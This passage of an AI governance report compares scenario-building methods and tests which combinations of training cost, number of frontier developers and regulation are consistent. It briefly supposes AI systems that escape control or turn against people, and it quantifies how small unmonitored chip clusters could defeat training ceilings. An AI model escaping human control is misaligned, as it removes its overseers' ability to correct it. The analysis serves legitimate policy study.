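Let *p* be one in a million.

| People able to attack | Stopped by policing | Of the rest, stopped by defences | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
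|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 100 million | 99% | 0% | 63% |
| 100 million | 99% | 99% | 1% |

Policing that was good enough becomes useless as a capability spreads to a hundred times as many people. But defences reduce the risk by as much as policing does, without requiring anyone to watch the population, so the argument for surveillance is strong only where defences are weak. The attacks the NCSC saw in 2026 don't come close to a black ball, since ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them. An engineered virus might, because it can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

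Critics also object that the proposed solution, a system that could watch everyone, would let a tyrant do terrible harm and might make the tyranny permanent. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and presents his hypothesis as something to investigate, without claiming that it is true. The system would also have to cover every country, because an attacker could work from one that refused to take part.

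Toner doubts that indefinite controls on AI would work. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. The Knight Institute adds that nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and argues that extraordinary powers over AI would need a correspondingly strong justification.

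These objections show that pervasive surveillance would be dangerous and might fail, but a society might still need it if destruction became easy and defence stayed hard. Nobody knows whether any technology will create that situation, and giving a government such powers before finding out would take away people's freedom to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

### Which options also make sense when leading is costly?

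Screening DNA orders, securing computer networks and supervising how hospitals or banks use AI don't depend on who built the model, so governments can start on them without settling the argument about compute. All three would be more effective if leading stayed costly, because defenders would have more time to prepare and could use the leaders' models while attackers had weaker ones.

Liability and release limits depend much more on the number of developers. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion could cover the damage from the $100 billion accident in the earlier example, so a court could make it pay the full cost. When only three companies have a dangerous capability, persuading them to hold it back can delay its spread by months. The June restrictions were a clumsy way to do this, but a settled procedure with published standards could be useful while there are few leaders. Its value would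 depend on what defenders did with the extra months. By November, they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

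## How do scenario builders test whether their assumptions fit together?

Whether a government should rely on limiting releases or on better defences depends on how many developers there will be, which depends partly on how much it costs to lead. Scenario builders who vary several such factors at once soon have too many scenarios to read, many of them inconsistent. One remedy is *general morphological analysis*, in which they list the factors, combine them in every possible way, and discard the combinations that contradict themselves. This works well for the factors they list, but two of the most carefully built sets of AI scenarios don't list the cost of leading as a separate factor, so their builders couldn't check it against the others.

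### Counting futures and checking pairs

A builder starts by choosing *parameters*, the factors that matter, and gives each one a short list of possible *values*. A *configuration* takes one value from each parameter and so describes one possible future. If there are N parameters, and the first has v1 values, the second v2 and so on, then

number of configurations = v1 × v2 × ... × vN

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) uses the example of a model that helped Swedish rescue services judge how well prepared they were for accidents with hazardous materials. Its five parameters, which include planning and training, have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values. That makes 768 configurations, already too many to discuss one by one.

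The builder therefore compares values two at a time and asks whether both could be true in the same future. This is a *cross-consistency assessment*. If two values are incompatible, the builder discards every configuration that contains both. N parameters form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and for each pair the builder checks every value of one parameter against every value of the other:

number of checks = the sum of vi × vj over all pairs of parameters

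The Swedish model has 10 pairs of parameters and needs 144 checks. In one check, the working group decided that a rescue service with a full preparedness plan could not have only basic training. Both parameters have four values, so that judgement alone rules out a sixteenth of the 768 configurations, or 48.

The savings grow quickly with the size of the model. These are Ritchey's figures for models in which every parameter has four values.

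| Parameters | Pairs of parameters | Checks | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 21 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 36 | 576 | 262,144 |

A tenth parameter would multiply the configurations by four but add only 144 checks. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that the assessment typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of the configurations. Checking pairs saves no work in very small models. Five yes-or-no parameters produce 32 configurations but need 40 checks, although each check is easier because it involves only two ideas.

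Checking assumptions in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them. Suppose a scenario has ten leading developers, each needs 2 million chips, and the world has 10 million. Any two of these assumptions could be true together, but all three can't, because the developers would need 20 million chips.

### Reasons for ruling a pair out

Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of incompatibility between assumptions. A *logical* incompatibility follows from the meaning of the words. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, building them only in the largest cities contradicted giving everybody the same quality of shelter. An *empirical* incompatibility depends on what we know about the world. A Japanese study of disaster planning ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody yet knows how to do it. A *normative* incompatibility is about what people should do. Swedish fire chiefs said that giving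 every rescue service specialised equipment without training anyone to use it was possible but bad policy.

Builders should keep empirical and normative judgements apart because empirical ones can go out of date. In 2024, a builder might reasonably have ruled out a model that advances the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute of the largest known training run, but Anthropic released such models in 2026. The risk with normative judgements is that nobody prepares for a future that builders removed because it was undesirable. Ritchey accepts normative constraints only if builders use them carefully and label them clearly. Builders can also mark a pair of assumptions as possible but unlikely, and they should write down the reason for each judgement while they still remember it.

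A subtler mistake is to rule out a pair of values that conflict only because of a third factor. Suppose a model has parameters for the cost of leading, the number of leaders, and whether rules on large data centres can prevent dangerous training. Many leaders and effective rules conflict only if training is cheap, because cheap training escapes the rules. Many leaders suggest cheap training but don't require it. If a dozen governments each paid for an enormous data centre, there would be many leaders, and inspectors could find every data centre. The builder should rule out cheap training combined with effective data-centre rules, but allow many leaders alongside effective rules. Ritchey warns that beginners often rule out both pairs, which deletes futures that make sense.

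In most models, between 1 and 10 per cent of configurations survive. Models of the distant future often keep many more, because it is hard to be confident that something won't happen in twenty years. A configuration that survives is consistent, but it may still be very unlikely.

### The British government's scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used a simplified form of this method in 2023. With the help of more than 70 experts, the office grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five critical ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level of use; and geopolitics. It gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other for consistency left 13 combinations, and the experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

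The last cut removed eight futures that had passed the consistency test, mainly because five are easier to use than 13. This is a sensible way to produce something officials will read, but a future's absence from the final set is not evidence that it is incoherent.

The definition of the access axis is a more serious problem for anyone interested in compute. GO-Science put control by large technology companies and "higher compute requirements" at one end, and start-ups, open-source developers and "lower compute requirements" at the other. Tying these factors together ruled out two combinations before the pairwise test could examine them. High compute requirements could coexist with many developers if many governments paid for the compute, and low requirements could coexist with few developers if one company kept secret a method that needs little compute.

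In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty and moved constraints such as compute from the ownership axis to the capability axis, where it thought they had a more direct effect. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 |
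| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 |

The number of leaders no longer determines the compute requirement by definition, which is an improvement. But the low end of the capability axis now begins with constraints slowing progress, so scarce compute is now part of the definition of low capability.

Open Frontier, the scenario with the widest distribution, ties for the lowest capability score. After 2028, conflict disrupts the supply of chips and progress slows. Businesses turn to open-weight models that need less compute, the gap between open and closed models narrows, and many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The followers catch up because the leaders have slowed down, not because anyone has found a cheap way to lead.

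The first set of scenarios included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 on both capability and access. Experts in the workshops behind that set had thought that open access fitted best with low capability, since open-source developers could catch up if progress was slow, so GO-Science evidently treated their view as a tendency and not a rule. The 2026 update merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off, which scores only 2 on distribution, and cut the capability score of Open Frontier's predecessor from 3 to 1. As a result, none of the current scenarios combines very capable AI with many leaders, the future that *cheap to lead* would most naturally produce.

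In the office's defence, it doesn't claim that the five scenarios are exhaustive, and most evidence still suggests that leading in AI is expensive. Even a capability score of 1 means AI far more capable than in mid-2026. In Open Frontier, criminals and states automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, so officials can still test their plans against dangerous, widely available models. But compute is scarce in that scenario, so a plan to restrict chips could look much better there than it would if frontier training needed few chips.

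In the update's notes on how the axes interact, the Government Office for Science writes that very high hardware costs might concentrate development in rich companies, or might stall progress and let open-weight developers catch up. A scenario builder who knows only that compute is expensive can't tell which will happen, because the outcome also depends on whether the leaders can keep improving their models. Cost therefore deserves separate treatment.

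Two scenarios can also get similar scores for different reasons. In Transformation Economy, development is concentrated because only two American companies have the capital and compute to keep training leading models. In Take-Off, a public-private partnership controls access to the best American models, and the main developers have stopped releasing open weights. Breaking up a company's hold on cloud computing might bring in competitors in Transformation Economy, but would do much less in Take-Off.

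Both sets of scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. Users therefore have to work out for themselves how governable each future is. To judge whether a licensing scheme for data centres would succeed in one of these futures, an official needs to know how much it costs there to train a dangerous model, which the scores don't show.

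### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a larger grid. It reduced 25 candidate parameters to nine, each of which is either true or false in a given future:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers know how to keep very capable AI aligned with their goals.
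- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- Powerful open-weight models are available.
- The United States and China have each launched huge projects to beat the other.
- A binding international agreement restricts AI development.

Nine yes-or-no parameters make 2^9, or 512, combinations. The scenario builders looked for pairs and triplets of parameter values they could discard as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and described four of them.

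| Combination removed | Combinations containing it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research and no solution to alignment | 128 | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| US-China race without automated research | 128 | Governments probably wouldn't race without it |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 128 | Misuse matters more for policy |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no international agreement | 64 | The three can't all be true |

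Some combinations contain more than one of these, so the numbers can't be added together. If these four were the only removals, 210 of the 512 combinations, or 41 per cent, would remain, far more than the 1 to 10 per cent that Ritchey considers typical. The builders then grouped what was left into about ten stories, which did more than the consistency checks to make the set manageable.

The reasons for these removals differ in kind. The doubt that governments would race without automated research is a debatable empirical judgement, because governments can race towards something they only expect. The first and third removals are about relevance. The Centre for Future Generations says it dropped the combination of open models and no misuse to focus on futures that matter more to policymakers, not because it was unlikely. A reader who treated the remaining futures as the only plausible ones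 would wrongly conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

The third removal is also poorly defined. The written explanation drops open models without large-scale misuse, but the code beside it marks the opposite combination, open models with inadequate safeguards. The builders probably meant what the explanation says, but they defined the safeguards parameter in terms of closed models and biological design tools, so it can't show whether anyone is misusing an open model. Ritchey calls the consistency assessment a "garbage detector" because it exposes vague concepts like this one, and he expects builders to redefine them.

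### A cost assumption inside a definition

The compute needed to train a frontier model enters through the definition of a powerful open-weight model, which must take more than 10^27 FLOP to train. None of the nine parameters is about training compute.

Defining a powerful model as one trained with more than 10^27 FLOP works only if powerful models keep needing large training runs. The definition was reasonable when the project began in 2024, because the threshold was more than twice the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that the builders estimated for the largest training run completed that year. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has since come close to GPT-5 on one broad index with about 170 times less compute than the definition requires. If Anthropic published the weights of most of its 2026 Claude models, the grid would still show that no powerful open-weight model was available.

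The error would be greatest if developing a leading model became cheap. The answer to the question about powerful open-weight models would still be no, even if anyone could download the best model in the world. A capability test would avoid this, but the scenario builders would have to choose one and keep it up to date.

The parameter for an international agreement has a related weakness. It uses a single yes or no to cover agreements that restrict models above a certain level of compute, risk or capability. If training became cheap, a compute limit would miss dangerous models that a capability limit might still cover. Because the parameter doesn't separate these agreements, scenario builders can't check which kind is compatible with cheap training.

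The Centre for Future Generations considered the supply of AI chips but set it aside as an "upstream" factor, meaning it matters mainly through its effects on the others. It wanted parameters that were as independent as possible and close to the decisions policymakers face. This approach keeps a grid small, but cost affects several of the remaining parameters, including whether one developer can stay a year ahead and how soon others can publish something as good. A builder who leaves cost out can't tell which combinations of those parameters are contradictory and which only look odd.

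### What the stories add

The finished scenarios address cost more explicitly than the grid does. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings, and classifies them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario begins with its main assumptions.

In "Big AI", access to compute determines capability, and the billions needed to train a frontier model keep newcomers out. The leaders also control chips, cloud services, data and distribution, so high training costs only partly explain their dominance. In "The Plateau", much larger training runs bring little improvement, while distillation produces small models that run on phones and laptops. In "Take-off", huge investments in data centres pay off and AI systems increasingly improve themselves.

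Readers can dispute assumptions stated this openly and check them against the rest of the work. In the "Take-off" story, training compute grows more than fivefold a year, but the method behind the project's charts starts from 3.5-fold growth and then assumes growth slows. Over five years, steady fivefold growth would multiply compute by 3,125, and steady 3.5-fold growth by 525. The mismatch doesn't ruin the scenario, but it leaves readers with two quite different answers about how expensive it becomes to lead.

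Two of the endings deal directly with the link between cost and regulation. In one, "Decentralised Mayhem", developers learn to compress the best models into much smaller ones with little loss of performance. Researchers later strip the safeguards from a powerful open model, and cyberattacks multiply. The United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A consistency check should flag the combination of compression and a compute limit, because someone could publish a compressed model whose own training stayed far below the limit. Most organisations in the scenario end up relying on better defences, and Özcan and colleagues don't present the ban as a solution.

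In "Multipolar World", the United States and China accept outside auditors at their main data centres after a nuclear standoff. The story leaves open whether more efficient methods could allow dangerous training on small underground clusters. Whether the agreement would work depends on the answer, because auditors at large data centres can't see small clusters.

### Giving cost its own place

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) also uses the centralisation of AI development as an axis for its eight scenarios, and an expert survey by Kilian and colleagues includes a dimension for how development is distributed. Either suits studies of power between states, but anyone using such an axis to test rules on compute also has to specify why development is concentrated or spread out.

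The British and European sets handle the cost of leading in four different ways.

| Scenario work | Where the cost of leading appears | What this makes hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | Inside the access axis | Many leaders despite high costs, or few despite low costs |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 update | Among the constraints on capability, and in some stories | Very capable AI that is cheap to build |
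| Centre for Future Generations, grid | Inside the definition of a powerful open-weight model | Powerful open models that took little compute |
| Özcan and colleagues, stories | Stated at the start of some scenarios | The effect of changing cost while everything else stays the same |

Adding cost as a separate parameter would take little extra work. It would have three values, one for each of the assumptions about leading and following, and would raise the number of combinations in the nine-question grid from 512 to 1,536. But the builders would need to add only 54 pairwise checks to the existing 144. Most would be quick, since the cost of training doesn't directly affect whether, for example, developers know how to align their models. The hard checks would involve front-runners, open-weight models and international agreements, where the builders would have to say how much compute they expect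 a dangerous model to need.

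## Which combinations of cost, leaders and regulation hold together?

With cost as a separate variable, a small grid can show which futures contradict themselves. The grid is original to this report. It combines the three cost assumptions with three numbers of leaders and five kinds of regulation, which makes 45 configurations and 39 pairs of values to check. On the evidence so far, seven configurations are impossible, 20 are possible only under some further condition, and 18 are possible without one.

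### What the categories mean

| Factor | Value | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Costly to lead and to follow | Leading takes billions of dollars a year, and matching last year's leader takes nearly as much |
| | Costly to lead, cheap to follow | Leading takes billions a year, but others match it within about a year for a tenth of the money or less |
| | Cheap to lead | A few million dollars is enough, with a final training run of 10^24 FLOP or less |
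| Leaders | One, a few, many | One developer at the frontier, two to nine, or at least ten |
| Regulation | Little | No special rules for frontier AI |
| | Thresholds with chip controls | Training FLOP determines which models the rules cover, and governments decide who gets advanced chips |
| | Oversight of named developers | Officials examine each frontier developer's research, security and internal use of models |
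| | International training ceiling | Nobody anywhere may train above a set FLOP total |
| | Controls on use plus defence | Rules for users and suppliers, and stronger defences, limit harm whoever built the model |

A kind of regulation fits a world if it could achieve its main purpose there for about ten years. A law that everyone evades doesn't fit, even if it stays in force. If frontier AI cost $100 million, it would fall between the categories, and judgements about what fits would depend mostly on how easily inspectors could find the chips.

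### The contested pairs

A costly frontier could have many leaders, although only three companies lead today. If a dozen developers each spent $25 billion a year on research compute, the total would be $300 billion, less than half of what the large cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which draws partly on a consultancy's figures, prices a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. Many governments could afford one, but they would have to keep buying larger ones.

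Few governments seem likely to pay for a frontier model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of middle-sized powers could feasibly produce frontier models, but countries that pool their money would add only one leader in total. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model on H100 chips for $8 million to $14 million, and a government content with such a model has little reason to spend billions on the best one. There can therefore be many leaders when leading is expensive, but only if states decide to pay.

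Oversight of named developers can work with many leaders if leading is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose this kind of oversight partly because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers and the government has little technical expertise to spare. But a dozen developers that each spent billions would still be easy to identify, especially if each answered to its own government. Oversight fails when there are many leaders *and* leading is cheap, because officials can't examine hundreds of small groups they have never heard of. Ruling out many leaders with oversight of named developers would therefore be the mistake Ritchey warns about, treating two conditions as incompatible when a third factor causes the conflict.

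A low cost of leading conflicts directly with compute thresholds and chip controls. Under the grid's definition, about 335 H100s could train a frontier model in a hundred days. The American rule on remote access, introduced in November 2026, starts at about 760 H100s. A threshold low enough to cover the frontier model would probably also cover projects like Brazil's, so it would no longer single out the models that need attention.

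An international ceiling works no better. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four specify compute limits. Those four ban training runs above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so a frontier run of 10^24 FLOP would not break any of the bans, although the strictest proposal would require approval for it.

Governments could set the ceiling lower, but then they would have to find almost every chip. Missing a small share of chips is tolerable when a frontier model takes a lot of compute to train, but makes the ceiling ineffective when it takes little. In the earlier example, inspectors missed 1 per cent of China's smuggled chips, or about 6,600 H100s. If a frontier model takes 10^27 FLOP, those chips would need about 14 years to train one. If it takes 10^26, they would need about 17 months. If it takes 10^24, they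 could train 20 in a hundred days.

Even if building frontier AI were cheap, one leader or a few could stay ahead for as long as nobody else had the method. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 per cent of the performance differences between language models to company-specific methods. But a secret method can leak, or rivals can work it out. A government could punish leaks and restrict research, which would help keep the method secret but not guarantee it.

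When followers can catch up cheaply, compute thresholds and ceilings work only temporarily, because followers later reach the leaders' capabilities with less compute than the limit. Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chip controls on a rival country. If a capability has a natural upper limit and the rival's hardware and methods keep improving exponentially, the controls only delay the rival.

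These judgements fill in the grid as follows.

| Cost and leaders | Little regulation | Thresholds with chip controls | Oversight of named developers | Training ceiling | Use controls plus defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly to lead and to follow** | | | | | |
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many | If states pay | If states pay | If states pay | If states pay | If states pay |
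| **Costly to lead, cheap to follow** | | | | | |
| One | Yes | For a time | Yes | For a time | Yes |
| A few | Yes | For a time | Yes | For a time | Yes |
| Many | If states pay | If states pay, for a time | If states pay | If states pay, for a time | If states pay |
| **Cheap to lead** | | | | | |
| One | With secrecy | No | With secrecy | No | With secrecy |
| A few | With secrecy | No | With secrecy | No | With secrecy |
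| Many | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Of the 38 possible configurations, 18 hold unconditionally, split 10, 6 and 2 across the three cost assumptions. The total of 18 doesn't depend on the most debatable judgements. Someone who thought states would never pay for many leaders could rule out the ten configurations that depend on such funding, leaving 28 possible, but the same 18 would hold unconditionally.

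All seven impossible combinations occur when leading is cheap. When leading is expensive, almost any number of leaders can coexist with almost any kind of regulation, so we can't infer much about how governments will regulate frontier AI from its high cost alone.

### Four worlds that hold together

In this scenario, leading developers learn to protect their methods and weights and to block distillation, so following them stays expensive. In 2032 there are six leaders, four American and two Chinese, and *thresholds with chip controls* work well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes institutions that would suit these conditions. National regulators would assess the largest training runs in advance and receive reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would monitor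 the national regulators. A separate agreement would limit the spread of advanced chips.

This world is internally consistent, but it is hard to reach from 2026, when well-funded followers are within a year of the leaders. Developers would have to become much better at keeping secrets and stay that way, because a single leak of a leader's weights would make following cheap again.

In the combination closest to the present, leading is expensive, following is cheap, there are few leaders, and regulation takes the form of *oversight of named developers*. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative rule, a company becomes subject to oversight when it spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Officials can then examine risks that a rule about individual models would miss. For example, a developer might have one model that is a highly capable agent but lacks dangerous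 knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. A developer might also fail to protect an important algorithm properly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

Followers in this scenario still catch up, often with open models that nobody supervises. By overseeing the leaders, the government learns what those models will probably be able to do some months later, which gives it time to prepare. But each government can supervise only the developers within its reach, so American examiners inside three American companies would learn little about a Chinese company that had caught up.

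In a third possible world, there is only one leader because the United States has merged its best developers into a national project. Leading is still costly and following is still cheap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says such a project would need to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid building AI that escapes control, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power.

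Oversight would be simpler in that there would be only one developer to examine, but the government would be supervising itself. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* guesses that centralising development would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but considers this very uncertain. Because it is cheap to follow the leader, the project would also have to keep producing better models just to stay a few months ahead.

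In the fourth world, a university department can build one of the best models, and hundreds of groups do. Governments rely on *controls on use plus defence*. They check orders for synthetic DNA, regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, and help organisations fix their software quickly. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that governments in a world like this should also pay attention to algorithms, data and scattered computing power. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that society can spread its defences widely, so one failure does less damage than it would if society relied on stopping the spread of AI, which depends on a single chokepoint.

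Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the tools first.

Fogelson and colleagues add that the safety of this world depends on whether the many safe AI systems can contain the few dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of building a system that turns against people. If one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If the safe systems can contain it, the same numbers look reassuring. The grid can't settle which is the case, because it tests only whether a world is consistent, not whether it is safe.

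### Cheap AI from a few licensed laboratories

Some combinations are attractive in each part, but the parts may not fit together. Suppose that in 2031 a minister announces that the world's best AI now costs $2 million to train, so every hospital, school and small business can benefit. The minister adds that the public is safe because only five laboratories have licences to build it, and inspectors visit all of them.

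The low cost that makes the first promise possible undermines the second. Suppose 2,000 organisations can afford to train such a model and the method is public. If 1 per cent of the unlicensed ones ignore the law, there will be about 20 unlicensed frontier developers, or four for every licensed one. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* makes the same objection to licensing in general, arguing that malicious developers can simply choose not to apply for a licence.

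The objection is weaker when leading is expensive. A company can't secretly spend billions of dollars on chips, electricity and staff, so a licensing authority would probably notice. In the minister's world, the authority would have to notice a few hundred chips, or a cloud bill of one or two million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger wouldn't cover a developer spending that little, since it is about 500 times as large as a $2 million bill.

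Secrecy could make the minister's plan work. If only the five laboratories knew the method, they would be the only leaders, matching the row for a few leaders with cheap leading. But inspectors would need to focus on preventing leaks, and the plan would provide safety only until someone outside found the same idea. The minister could also keep the licences but stop claiming that they limit who can build frontier AI. The licences might still help customers choose a careful supplier, and courts could hold the five laboratories to a high standard, but protection from everyone else would have to come from defences.

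### Where the grid is too simple

There are only 45 configurations, so it is better to read every one than to check the 39 pairs. Checking pairs would save hardly any work, and it would miss the conflict among a low cost of leading, many leaders and oversight of named developers, because any two of those can coexist.

The three factors also influence one another. Ritchey notes that a consistency check tests only whether two things can coexist, not whether one causes the other. Causes matter here because regulation can change the number of leaders. A national project would reduce several leaders to one. Export controls could push a country's developers out of the lead. Smaller developers might give up if governments made every developer pay for the same expensive audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high spending trigger to avoid some of this pressure by exempting small companies.

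The effect of a mandatory audit depends on how much it costs to lead. A $20 million audit adds less than 0.1 per cent to a research budget of $25 billion. If leading costs $5 million, the same audit makes it five times as expensive, but only for developers who obey the law. The requirement would reduce the number of law-abiding leaders without affecting the rest, so the remaining leaders would be less trustworthy on average.

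The five kinds of regulation don't cover every possibility either, and real governments would combine several. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a situation that fits none of them, in which countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. This too depends on cost, because countries can see and attack a project that needs many thousands of chips but might not find one that needs a few hundred.

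A consistent combination may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that light regulation is unlikely to be stable in the long run, because governments will probably get more involved as AI becomes militarily and economically important. The grid marks light regulation as possible under every cost assumption, but it doesn't show how long governments would keep it that way.

Different capabilities can also belong in different rows. Fogelson and colleagues expect development to be concentrated in some fields and widespread in others. A government worried about biological weapons should therefore consider the cost of building a model that can help make them, even if the best general model costs far more.

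### How a ceiling can become inconsistent

Suppose an international ceiling on training compute takes effect in a world with a few leaders, where leading and following are both costly. The grid marks this world as consistent. As in Scher and colleagues' proposal, the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and anyone may keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Training a model better than any existing one would take 10^26 FLOP.

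The table shows what it would take to beat the best model from before the ceiling if governments neglected the proposal's research restrictions, researchers published their findings, and methods improved tenfold a year. It uses the same chip speeds and rental prices as before.

| Years under the ceiling | FLOP needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Rental cost | Does the ceiling still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
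| 0 | 10^26 | about 33,500 | $120 million to $240 million | Yes, because a forbidden run needs a large data centre |
| 1 | 10^25 | about 3,350 | $12 million to $24 million | Yes, but inspectors have to find much smaller clusters |
| 2 | 10^24 | about 335 | $1.2 million to $2.4 million | Only if officials refuse approval or lower the limit |
| 3 | 10^23 | about 33 | $120,000 to $240,000 | No, because 16 unmonitored chips can finish in about seven months |

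By the end of the second year, leading has become cheap, partly because of the ceiling. A company with $25 billion can legally use no more training compute than a start-up with $2 million, so anyone who catches up with the old frontier has caught up with the leaders. Without the ceiling, the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe would put the richest developers ahead again. There is now room for many leaders, instead of the few who stayed ahead because they could outspend everyone else.

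The speed of the change depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved threefold a year, each row of the table would take about 2.1 years instead of one, and the ceiling would fail after 6.3 years. At 60-fold a year, it would fail after about 20 months. If restrictions on research cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the ceiling would last about 17 years.

The restrictions would have to cover more than new discoveries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends securing the algorithms and data that AI developers already have, and preventing the spread of AI systems that could automate the forbidden research. Under most plausible arrangements, automating it would require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so securing the weights would help even if inspectors missed some chips.

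The number of chips also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries monitor each other and either can secretly resume development. If the world's computing power keeps growing, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. For example, a country that could secretly use 20,000 H100s would need about 168 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the number it could secretly use grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI compute recently has, the same run would take about 25 days two years later, even without better methods.

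In Gan's model, the two countries can sustain an agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If both do matching safety research and can verify each other's work, the agreement lasts until about month 26. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the growing supply of chips alone could end an agreement within three years.

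A ceiling can also fail more gradually than the table shows. Governments could lower the 16-chip limit after the first year and stop approving runs near the ceiling after the second, but they might lose political support before they run out of technical options.

A world can also move down the grid without a ceiling or breakthrough. If returns to extra compute diminish as Gundlach and colleagues expect, leading could become cheap in practice while the biggest companies were still building enormous data centres. Officials who judged the situation by the size of those data centres could keep relying on thresholds that no longer worked.
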